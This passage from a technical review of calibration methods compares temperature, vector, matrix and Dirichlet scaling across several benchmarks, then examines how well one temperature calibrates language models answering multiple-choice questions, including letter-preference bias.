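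Temperature scaling is the special case W = I/T and b = 0, where I is the identity matrix. The softmax gives ln pₖ = zₖ − c, where c = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) is the same for every class. The score of class k is therefore zₖ/T − c/T, and the shared term c/T cancels in the softmax, which leaves softmax(z/T).

Under the Dirichlet model, a single temperature is exactly right if the classes have a symmetry that real classes rarely have. They must be equally common, and the Dirichlet parameters for inputs of class i must be 1 + 1/T for class i and 1 for every other class. For T = 2, these parameters are 1.5 and 1.

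Berta and colleagues derive matrix scaling differently, by extending their two-class analysis of logistic regression. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance (the same spreads and correlations), matrix scaling is exactly the right correction. If the covariances differ, the right correction also contains products of logits and has K³ + K² + K coefficients for K classes, which is 1,110 for ten classes and about a billion for 1,000. They did not try to fit this larger correction with more than two classes.

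### How many numbers each map needs

| Classes | Temperature | Vector, 2K | Matrix or Dirichlet, K(K + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 128,000 | 1 | 256,000 | 16,384,128,000 |

The number of classes in the last row matches the vocabulary size of a large language model. At two bytes per number, the full matrix would take up about 33 gigabytes, which is too large to use as a small correction. A few of matrix scaling's parameters are redundant, since adding a constant to all the offsets or to a whole column of W doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but K² − 1 remain. Vector scaling would still be feasible at that size.

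### Overfitting and the ODIR penalty

Temperature scaling is a special case of every other map in the table, so the larger maps always reach an equal or lower log-loss on the held-out examples. That advantage may not carry over to new examples. The usual experiment on CIFAR-100 has only about 50 held-out photographs per class, so some of the 10,100 numbers in matrix scaling will fit chance patterns in those photographs. If three photographs of otters happen to have a high logit for "bus", the fitted map may raise the probability of "otter" when the logit for "bus" is high.

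The entries of the matrix can also grow without limit during fitting, just as a temperature can shrink toward zero. Once a matrix ranks the correct class first for every held-out example, multiplying all its entries by a larger number keeps lowering the held-out loss. The predictions on new photographs are then almost certain and often wrong. Silva Filho and colleagues compare matrix scaling to adding another fully connected layer to the network, in which every output depends on every input.

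Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling performed badly. Kull and colleagues quote them as concluding that any map with tens of thousands of parameters "will overfit to a small validation set, even when applying regularization". Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss.

Kull and colleagues disputed the last part of that verdict. They agreed that the maps overfit, but argued that the penalty had to suit the problem. Their version is off-diagonal and intercept regularisation (ODIR), which minimises

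average log-loss + λ × (average of Wᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j) + μ × (average of bⱼ²)

The constants λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Kull and colleagues chose them by cross-validation. They divided the held-out data into five parts, fitted the map on four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. The offsets have their own penalty because they add to the scores, while the weights multiply them. ODIR does not penalise the diagonal, so even a very strong penalty leaves one free multiplier per class. An ordinary L2 penalty on all the weights also shrinks the diagonal, which pulls every prediction towards the same vector.

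The difference matters when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, Kull and colleagues' wide 32-layer network had a log-loss of 1.802 before calibration and 0.945 after temperature scaling. Dirichlet calibration reached 1.087 with the L2 penalty and 0.953 with ODIR. ODIR removed most of the damage from overfitting but still did no better than a single temperature on this network.

### The experiments of 2019

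Kull and colleagues first tested 11 kinds of classifier, from decision trees to a small neural network, on 21 data sets with 3 to 15 classes. They ranked six correction methods and the uncorrected model on each of the 231 combinations of classifier and data set. Dirichlet calibration with an L2 penalty had the best average rank on log-loss, at 2.25, compared with 4.61 for temperature scaling and 5.54 for no correction. The Dirichlet-corrected probabilities passed a statistical test of class-wise calibration more than 60 per cent of the time.

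Some of that lead comes from a fault in the comparison. The supplement lists results on 20 data sets for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as if they were independent. On eight of them, the log-loss after temperature scaling is higher than equal probabilities would give. On satellite images with six classes, for example, the log-loss is 3.87 both before and after temperature scaling, while equal probabilities would give log 6, or 1.79. As with some of Chidambaram and Ge's results, this suggests that the search for T failed. Dirichlet calibration reached 0.36 on the same images, but these figures don't show how close a properly fitted temperature would have come. For the small neural network, the ranks were much closer, at 2.2 for Dirichlet calibration and 2.9 for temperature scaling.

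The other set of experiments covered 14 deep networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, each with 5,000 or 6,000 held-out images. The next table gives class-wise ECE, which applies ECE to the probability of each class separately. LeNet-5 is a small network from 1998.

| Network and data | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix, ODIR | Dirichlet, ODIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
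| Wide 32-layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Wide 32-layer, CIFAR-100 | 0.420 | 0.186 | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 0.473 | 0.385 | 0.203 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 0.470 | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.186 |

(The paper defines class-wise ECE as an average over classes, but these figures are evidently totals. The gap for a class cannot exceed its average predicted probability plus its frequency, so with 100 classes the average gap cannot exceed 0.02.)

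Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling help LeNet-5 much more than temperature scaling, which hardly improves it. Their advantage is smaller on the stronger networks, and all four methods perform almost equally on DenseNet-40. On average over all 14 networks, vector scaling ranked best on class-wise ECE, at 2.29 out of six, compared with 3.71 for temperature scaling. On log-loss, matrix scaling with ODIR ranked best, at 1.64, followed by Dirichlet calibration with ODIR at 2.93, vector scaling at 3.14 and temperature scaling at 3.5.

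Kull and colleagues also tested whether the off-diagonal weights helped by setting them to zero in each fitted matrix and measuring the log-loss again. For six of the 14 networks, the log-loss changed by less than 0.0001, so ODIR had in effect reduced the matrix to its diagonal. For the other eight, the log-loss became significantly worse, and the full matrix had beaten vector scaling on all eight. Some networks therefore have errors that involve pairs of classes, and 5,000 images were enough to correct some of these errors.

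### Structured matrix scaling

Cross-validating two penalties for every new model is slow, and many users would skip it. Berta and colleagues looked for a penalty that works without tuning. Their method, structured matrix scaling, first applies temperature scaling, so that the logits of confident and cautious models have a common scale. It then fits

softmax((I + diag(v) + M) ln p + b)

where p is the vector of tempered probabilities and M has zeros on its diagonal. When v, M and b are all zero, the map leaves the tempered probabilities unchanged. A strong penalty therefore leads back to plain temperature scaling, and a weaker one allows class-specific multipliers, offsets and pairwise corrections. Structured vector scaling is the same method without M.

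The strength of each penalty depends on the number of parameters in the group and on n, the number of held-out examples. With all the constants in their formula set to 1, which was the starting point of their search for default values, the penalty on the off-diagonal weights is

(K(K − 1) / n) × (sum of Mᵢⱼ²)

With 5,000 examples, the penalty coefficient on each squared weight is 0.018 with ten classes and 1.98 with 100. ODIR averages over the weights, so if λ stays the same, its coefficient falls from λ/90 with ten classes to λ/9,900 with 100. Unless cross-validation raises λ to compensate, ODIR's penalty on each weight therefore weakens as more classes make overfitting more likely.

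Berta and colleagues compared the methods on tabular data, using three test splits per data set for a total of 1,365 experiments. The table shows the average change in each score, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Structured vector | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
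| Matrix, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet, ODIR with fixed λ and μ | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Structured matrix | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Structured matrix scaling beat all the other methods in a significance test on log-loss. It was also about 70 times faster to fit than Dirichlet calibration.

However, the comparison puts Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage. The method was so slow that Berta and colleagues fixed its penalties at 0.001 instead of tuning them for each data set as Kull and colleagues recommend. The effect is visible on CIFAR-100, where both teams used the same networks. In the next table, the "tuned" columns give the differences between Kull and colleagues' log-losses before and after correction, and the other columns give the changes that Berta and colleagues report.

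| Network, CIFAR-100 | Temperature | Matrix, no penalty | Dirichlet, fixed | Dirichlet, tuned | Matrix, tuned ODIR | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | +28.98 | +1.075 | −0.958 | −0.966 | −0.970 |
| LeNet-5 | −0.134 | +8.20 | +0.166 | −0.294 | −0.297 | −0.273 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.36 | +0.400 | −0.598 | −0.620 | −0.608 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | −0.410 | +37.59 | +1.201 | −0.408 | −0.426 | −0.437 |
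| Wide 32-layer | −0.858 | +25.52 | +0.540 | −0.849 | −0.869 | −0.869 |

Without a penalty, matrix scaling does serious harm. Log-loss rises by 30 or so, which means that the corrected model often gives the true class a probability very close to zero. Dirichlet calibration also does harm with a fixed weak penalty, but with tuned penalties it is about as good as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling with tuned ODIR is about as good as structured matrix scaling. (Kull and colleagues averaged the predictions of five fits, which may have helped a little.) On these networks, the main advantage of structured matrix scaling is that it reaches about the same result without tuning.

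### CalArena

The largest comparison so far is from May 2026. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compared about 20 correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each of which pairs a trained model with a data set. Most of the experiments have only two classes. There are 632 with more than two:

- 520 use eight classical models, such as decision-tree ensembles and logistic regression, on 65 tabular data sets
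- 84 use 11 advanced tabular models, including recent foundation models, on eight data sets
- 20 use image networks on six data sets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100
- 8 use image networks on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes

Their main measure is the improvement in Brier score on test data. A correction method uses only the model's output and cannot add information about the input, so it cannot reduce the refinement loss, the part of the score that reflects how well the model separates the classes. Any expected improvement must therefore come from calibration. The Brier score also penalizes methods that discard distinctions the model had made, as binning does.

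CalArena ranks methods by win rate, the share of other methods that a method beats on an experiment. Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate over the first three groups, followed by structured vector scaling and plain vector scaling. The win rate of structured matrix scaling was close to 0.7 on the classical tabular models and close to 0.95 on the image networks. On the advanced tabular models, it was level with vector scaling and with spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve to each class separately and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

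Unlike the win rates, the next table shows how large the differences are. It gives the average improvement in Brier score, so here positive numbers are better.

| Correction | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Image networks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.0517 | not run |
| Structured vector | 0.0052 | 0.0002 | 0.0480 | 0.0033 |
| Vector, no penalty | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.0483 | 0.0000 |
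| Temperature | 0.0041 | −0.0002 | 0.0409 | 0.0032 |
| Ensemble temperature | 0.0042 | 0.0000 | 0.0406 | 0.0042 |
| Dirichlet, fixed penalty | 0.0036 | −0.0001 | 0.0006 | not run |
| Matrix, no penalty | −0.0004 | −0.0006 | −0.1012 | not run |

On the image networks, the best method improves the Brier score about 25% more than temperature scaling does. On the classical tabular models, the best method improves it about 50% more, although both methods' improvements there are small. The advanced tabular models hardly need correcting. The gain from structured matrix scaling is 0.0002, with a margin of error of 0.0004.

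Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration are roughly level with temperature scaling by win rate. On images, they do much worse by average, because a disastrous result can greatly worsen an average but counts as only one loss in a win rate.

This ranking calls for a little caution. The four people who built CalArena also invented structured matrix scaling, and they chose the method's default settings using 33 of the 65 data sets in the classical tabular group, so that group is not an independent test. The image networks are an independent test, and the method did best on them. CalArena also gives every method fixed settings, which again puts Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage. It includes no language models, and notes that next-token prediction has so many classes that only a few of the methods are applicable.

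CalArena also settles whether it is better to fit to logits or to log-probabilities, which Kull and colleagues left open. Logits contain slightly more information than probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kull and colleagues thought this might favour matrix scaling, which uses logits, over Dirichlet calibration, which uses log-probabilities. Matrix scaling did have the lower log-loss on 11 of their 14 networks, but on average by less than 1 per cent. In CalArena, fitting to log-probabilities was never significantly worse than fitting to logits. On ImageNet, vector scaling did much better with log-probabilities, and with raw logits it never improved on the uncorrected model.

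For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same probabilities because they differ only by a constant. After multiplying by (1.2, 1, 1), the gap between the first two classes is 1.4 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so the corrected confidences differ. Scaling log-probabilities instead avoids this because they are the same in both cases.

### Which correction suits which problem

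With two classes, most of these distinctions disappear. Vector scaling of log-probabilities, matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration all reduce to

log-odds = a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c

which is beta calibration, an earlier method for two classes (except that beta calibration does not allow the corrected probability to fall as p rises). It was among the top three two-class methods in CalArena. The other two were Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by a constant and adds an offset, and quadratic scaling, which adds a term in the square of the logit. All three can correct a bias towards one class. Their lead over temperature scaling is small, however: on the classical tabular models, quadratic scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0036 and temperature scaling by 0.0024.

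In CalArena, spline calibration was slightly more likely to win than structured matrix scaling on classical tabular data with three classes. Structured matrix scaling moved ahead as CalArena added data sets with four, five and six classes. Fitting each class separately and rescaling afterwards becomes less reliable as the number of classes grows, because rescaling disturbs the probabilities that the separate fits corrected. At 100 classes, structured matrix scaling is still practical and usually the best choice.

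At 1,000 classes, a full matrix was too slow for CalArena to fit. Vector scaling without a penalty gained nothing on average, and structured vector scaling was almost exactly level with a single temperature. The winner was ensemble temperature scaling, which takes a weighted average of three predictions:

w₁ × p(T) + w₂ × p + w₃ × (1/K)

Here p(T) is the tempered prediction, p is the original prediction, 1/K is an equal probability for every class, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. None of the three parts changes the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same. The map can still correct more than a temperature alone, because it doesn't have to change the log-ratios between class probabilities by the same factor.

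On ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling improved the Brier score by 0.001 more than temperature scaling did, but it improved log-loss less, by 0.026 compared with 0.040. This is odd because ensemble temperature scaling includes temperature scaling as the case w₁ = 1, and with only three free parameters it is unlikely to overfit much. If it minimises log-loss, as CalArena describes, it should do at least about as well on that score. The code may not be reaching the minimum, so the lead in Brier score is not yet a strong reason to prefer ensemble temperature scaling.

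The amount of held-out data matters mostly in relation to the number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 held-out images, matrix scaling has about 45 examples per parameter. Even without a penalty, it came within 0.012 of temperature scaling's log-loss on four networks and clearly beat it on LeNet-5. On CIFAR-100, with half an example per parameter, it failed completely. Vector scaling has fewer parameters, so it runs into the same problem only when there are more classes. On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues found that vector scaling without a penalty raised a DenseNet's log-loss by 0.007, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.035. With a penalty that adapts to the data, sample size matters less in choosing a method. When Berta and colleagues grouped their tabular data sets by number of classes and by number of held-out examples, structured matrix scaling, which uses such a penalty,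 had the best average rank in every group.

The choice depends mainly on how the probabilities will be used. If only the confidence in the top class matters, temperature scaling does nearly as well as the larger maps. On CalArena's image networks, structured matrix scaling lowered ECE by 8.9 percentage points and temperature scaling by 8.6. If the other classes matter too, as they do for a physician weighing several diagnoses, the larger maps do better, provided they have a suitable penalty. They can also change the predicted class. Structured matrix scaling raised accuracy on the image networks by 0.8 percentage points, while Dirichlet calibration with its fixed penalty lowered it by 1.3.

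Keeping every prediction the same requires a map that preserves the order of the classes, as temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling do. Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues proposed a much more flexible family of order-preserving functions in 2020, but these were too slow to include in CalArena, so it is unclear how much they would add.

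## Does one temperature calibrate a language model choosing among fixed options?

A language model is a classifier over its whole vocabulary, but the token it predicts is usually only part of an answer. Multiple-choice questions are an exception. If a prompt lists four options under the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:", the next token can be the entire answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives this as a case where it makes sense to treat next-token calibration as calibration of the answer. The model is then an ordinary four-class classifier, and we can fit a temperature to it in the usual way.

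### From the vocabulary to four options

To get the four probabilities, the user runs the model once on the prompt, takes the logits of the four letter tokens and applies the softmax to those alone. This is the same as dividing each letter's full-vocabulary probability by the sum of all four. Suppose the model gives A 0.36, B 0.18, C 0.04 and D 0.02, and the remaining 0.40 goes to tokens that would begin a sentence, such as "The". Dividing the letters' probabilities by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. A's original 0.36 was low mainly because the model might have opened its reply with a different word.

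Dividing every logit in the vocabulary by T and then renormalising over the four answer letters gives the same probabilities as dividing only the letters' logits, because the ratios between the letters' probabilities are the same either way. Without renormalisation the results differ, because a higher temperature also moves probability to tokens that are not options. Not all published studies renormalise, so their calibration errors are not strictly comparable.

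The letter with the highest first-token probability is also not always the model's real answer. An instruct model, which is further trained to follow instructions, may write a sentence that gives a different answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two answers and argues that instruct models are more robust than their first-token probabilities suggest.

### The first measurements

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models with 110 million parameters each. They trained each model further on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four sentences best continues a story. ECE was already between 1.8 and 2.7 percentage points before temperature scaling, which lowered it to about 1.

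They then used the same temperatures on harder data for the same kinds of task. The last column shows the temperature they got by fitting to that harder data instead.

| Model and new data | Temperature from the original task | ECE before | ECE after | Temperature fitted to the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentences from other genres | 1.20 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.41 |
| BERT, paraphrases from Twitter | 1.34 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 2.91 |
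| BERT, adversarial continuations | 0.99 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 3.61 |
| RoBERTa, sentences from other genres | 1.16 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases from Twitter | 1.39 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 2.79 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial continuations | 1.10 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.77 |

The old temperature removes about half the error or more when the two temperatures are close, but little or none when they are far apart. A temperature fitted on one kind of question can therefore be nearly useless on another, even for the same model.

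BERT and RoBERTa needed training on each task before they could choose among its labels, but later models can answer directly from a prompt. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied base models (trained only to predict the next token) with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

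A model that has to produce the answer itself divides its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither probability is its confidence in Washington. If the options are lettered, all of that probability can go to one token.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. These models looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The correction is strong. If a model gives one option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, T = 2.5 lowers its confidence to 0.68. The same temperature working on all three tests is encouraging, though Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

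*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, damages a model's good calibration. The degree of miscalibration varies a lot between models. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right 93 per cent of the time when its average probability was 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time at a similar probability.

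### Instruct models are overconfident but still informative

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 instruct models on five multiple-choice data sets, using two prompt phrasings. They let each model reply, found the answer letter in the reply and recorded the probability the model had assigned to that letter over its full vocabulary. Most of the models were clearly overconfident.

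More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21 (p = 0.47), but fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and Luo and colleagues saw calibration error fall steadily with model size on medical questions. Discrimination did improve with accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC. Falcon 7B had an accuracy of 29 per cent and an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while GPT-4 Turbo had an accuracy of 87 per cent and an AUROC of 0.86.

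Temperature scaling is well suited to these models because their confidence, although too high, helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It can do little for a model whose confidence is the same for both. Plaut and colleagues used this information without calibrating the models. They used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which the model should decline to answer, and this substantially improved scores that penalised wrong answers.

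Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that most of the calibration error added after fine-tuning comes from preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They measured ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, for three successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B. ECE was 14.9 points after fine-tuning on example replies, 25.1 after preference training, and 25.2 after a last stage that rewards answers a program can verify. These results cover only one family of models.

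One way to improve calibration is to change the training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues that proposes calibration-aware fine-tuning. Fitting a temperature takes much less compute, but it normally needs labelled questions.

### Fitting the temperature without labels

The base model's confidence can be used in place of labels if it is well calibrated. The simplest approach is to give both models the same unlabelled questions and choose the T that brings the instruct model's option probabilities closest to the base model's, measured by KL divergence.

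Fitting the temperature T to the base model's probabilities tends to make the instruct model underconfident. On some questions the two models choose different options, and the base model's probabilities describe how likely its own answer is to be right. For example, the base model might prefer B and give A only 0.2, while the instruct model chooses A. Post-training usually improves accuracy, so A may well be right more than 20 per cent of the time, but fitting to the target of 0.2 raises T.

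Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature for a single such question is infinite whenever the base model gives the instruct model's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. This is true for two options but not always for four. By the same calculus as for log-loss, the best temperature is infinite only if the instruct model's average logit, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than its plain average. With instruct logits of (3, 2, 0, 0) and base probabilities of (0.2, 0.7, 0.05, 0.05), the weighted average is 2 and the plain average is 1.25, so the best temperature is finite, at about 2.2. Their practical point still holds, since fitting to the disagreements alone drove the temperature to very high values in their experiments on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat.

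Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore fits T only on questions where both models choose the same option. The next table compares DACA with a temperature fitted on labelled questions. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. All figures are ECE in percentage points.

| Instruct model and data | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature fitted with labels |
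|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B, MMLU | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, MMLU | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, MedMCQA | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MedMCQA | 26.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Much of the 8 or 9 points of error that remain on MMLU after correction may be noise. These errors are averages of 57 separate estimates, one per subject, and ECE is biased upwards in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 100 questions, with confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and bins of width 0.1, would have an ECE of about 7 points from chance alone. Small samples also explain how a method without labels can beat one that uses them, since each subject had its own temperature and few labelled questions to fit it on.

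The base model doesn't have to be the one the instruct model was trained from. DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2 to 7.0 points with Gemma-3-12B's base model as the reference, although the two models have different developers. Temperature scaling can work through an interface that discloses only probabilities, but if the top option has probability 1 and the rest have 0, no finite temperature changes them. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, GPT-4o returned a confidence of exactly 1 for 22.7 per cent of questions, and GPT-4o Mini for 45.7 per cent.

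Discarding the disagreements removes the questions on which post-training changed the model most. Luo and colleagues' second method, Dual-Align, keeps them. It computes option probabilities at every layer of both models and finds the layer where the two begin to diverge most sharply. It then uses entropy to measure how evenly the predicted letter's logit is spread across the layers from that layer onward. The fit mostly matches this entropy on questions where the models diverge sharply, and mostly matches the final probabilities on other questions, as in the simplest approach. Dual-Align still produces one temperature for all questions.

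| Instruct model, MMLU | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

It is not very clear why matching entropies across layers should calibrate a model. Luo and colleagues prove an upper bound on a form of calibration error, but the bound includes a constant that matching the entropies does not reduce. The result in the last column is firmer. A single well-chosen temperature lowers the ECE of all three models to about 5 points or less, so a temperature can correct most of the error in their top-option confidence.

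More flexible corrections don't improve on a single temperature. For Qwen2.5-72B on MedMCQA, DACA reached an ECE of 3.9 points with a temperature, 4.1 with vector scaling and 4.4 with matrix scaling. But ECE can largely miss an error that depends on the answer option's letter, so *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports class-wise ECE for multiple-choice questions.

### A preference for a letter

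Many language models favour some option letters regardless of what the options say. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces this bias mainly to the letter tokens, which a model gives unequal probabilities before it considers the content. A smaller and less regular part comes from an option's position in the list. The favoured letter varies. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D.

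Suppose a model's letter preference multiplies the correct probabilities by 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D, and the softmax then rescales the products to sum to 1.

| Question | Correct probabilities for A, B, C, D | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Evidence for B | 0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.48, 0.08, 0.04 |
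| Evidence for D | 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.45 | 0.375, 0.20, 0.20, 0.225 |

Calibrating the first question requires an infinite temperature. In the second, T = 0.42 would raise B's probability to the correct 0.60 but leave A's at 0.39, almost twice what it should be. In the third, the model chooses A when D is the best answer, and no temperature can put D ahead.

Contextual calibration corrects all three. It first gives the model a prompt with the same format but no content, for example with "N/A" in place of the question and the options. Any difference between the letters' probabilities must then come from the model's bias toward certain letters. In this example, the probabilities would be 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The method divides the model's probabilities on each real question by these four numbers and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the third question, the division gives 0.75, 1,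 1 and 2.25, which add up to 5, so the corrected probabilities are 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.45.

Dividing by a probability is the same as subtracting its logarithm from the logit:

corrected logit of option k = zₖ − ln(probability of k on the empty prompt)

Contextual calibration is therefore vector scaling with every multiplier fixed at 1 and the offsets taken from one prompt instead of fitted to labels. It can't correct general overconfidence, which requires a multiplier. An instruct model that is both overconfident and biased toward particular options needs the offsets and a temperature. With four options, that means fitting three independent offsets and one temperature, so a modest labelled set would be enough to fit them together.

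The empty prompt is an unusual input, and a model's letter preferences on it may differ from those on real questions. One can also estimate the offsets without labels by rotating the options of some real questions so that each option appears once under each letter. Suppose a letter's log-probability is the sum of a term for the letter, a term for the option's content and a constant for each ordering. Averaging over the four rotations then gives every letter the same contribution from content and constants, so the remaining differences are the letter preferences. Because A always comes first, the estimate combines preference for the letter with preference for the position, but this does no harm if future questions use the same layout.

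*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced a label-free correction of this type, called PriDe, and reports that it greatly reduces the bias and carries over between subject areas. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), when a model's answer changed after the options were reordered, the new answer tended to be a letter that PriDe estimated the model favoured. Dividing out the estimated preference reduced this tendency, but the answers changed almost as often as before, so an offset can reduce a steady preference for a letter without making the model's choices stable.

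Some biases depend on an option's wording. Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D in MMLU questions with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped, and the calibration of D's probability became much worse, because even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. The letter was the same in both versions, so an offset for D fitted on ordinary questions would not have fixed this.

### A temperature for each task or token

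Different data need different temperatures, as Desai and Durrett found, and offsets do not solve this problem. It also affects newer models. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) used 3,884 held-out questions to fit separate temperatures for multiple-choice, yes-or-no and scoring questions. For Qwen models trained on such decisions, many of the fitted temperatures were below 1, which would have made the models more confident. The developers replaced these temperatures with 1, a safeguard that Mattei and Loureiro also suggest.

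If each task has labelled questions, the simplest solution is to fit one temperature per task. *Thermometer* (2024) addresses tasks that have none. It trains a small auxiliary model on labelled data from other tasks. This model predicts a temperature for the new task from the language model's hidden states (the vectors that the network computes on the way to its logits). The approach depends on the new task resembling some of the training tasks. A task with an unfamiliar kind of difficulty could get the wrong temperature, and without labels the user would have no direct way to notice.

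Adaptive temperature scaling goes further and predicts a temperature for every token. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) introduced it for models trained with human feedback. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, describe its design. A single additional transformer block, the building unit of these models, takes the last layer's hidden states h and produces one number per position. The temperature at position t is

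1/Tₜ = exp(ψ(h)ₜ)

where ψ is the function that the block computes. The exponential guarantees a positive temperature. Training adjusts only this block, and it uses a special loss called selective smoothing. If the language model's top token matches the reference text, the loss is −(1 − α) log p(correct token). If not, the loss is α times the average of −log p over the whole vocabulary, which is lowest when all tokens are equally likely. The block therefore learns to sharpen the distribution where the model tends to be right and flatten it where the model tends to be wrong.

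The constant α matters more than it might seem. Take a group of positions where the top token is right with frequency a, and suppose the model could choose its confidence freely and spread the rest evenly over a very large vocabulary. The loss would then be lowest at a confidence of

(1 − α)a / ((1 − α)a + α(1 − a))

This equals a only when α is one half. For a = 0.75, setting α to 0.25 gives a confidence of 0.90. Unlike ordinary log-loss, selective smoothing is therefore not a proper score in general, and a poor choice of α can make a model overconfident.

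*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* fitted the block on general instructions and replies and tested it on separate tasks, including MMLU with the softmax restricted to the option letters. In the MMLU test, only the temperature at the answer position matters, so the method gives each question its own temperature. This could correct a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. It could also improve discrimination by lowering confidence more on questions the model is likely to get wrong. On open-ended questions, however, Lamb and colleagues found that a single temperature gave better confidence in meanings.

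Neither Thermometer nor adaptive temperature scaling can remove a letter preference, because both still apply one temperature to all the options of a question.

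## How is confidence in the meaning of an answer defined and measured?

In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a language model asked for the capital of France, without a list of options, might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These three strings of tokens have the same meaning. As with the two wordings of "Washington" in the previous section, the probability of any one string is not the model's confidence in the answer.

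The usual solution is to add the probabilities up. A semantic class is a set of answers that mean the same thing in reply to a given question, and its probability is the sum over all the strings in it:

P(class c | question x) = Σ P(string s | x), for all strings s in c

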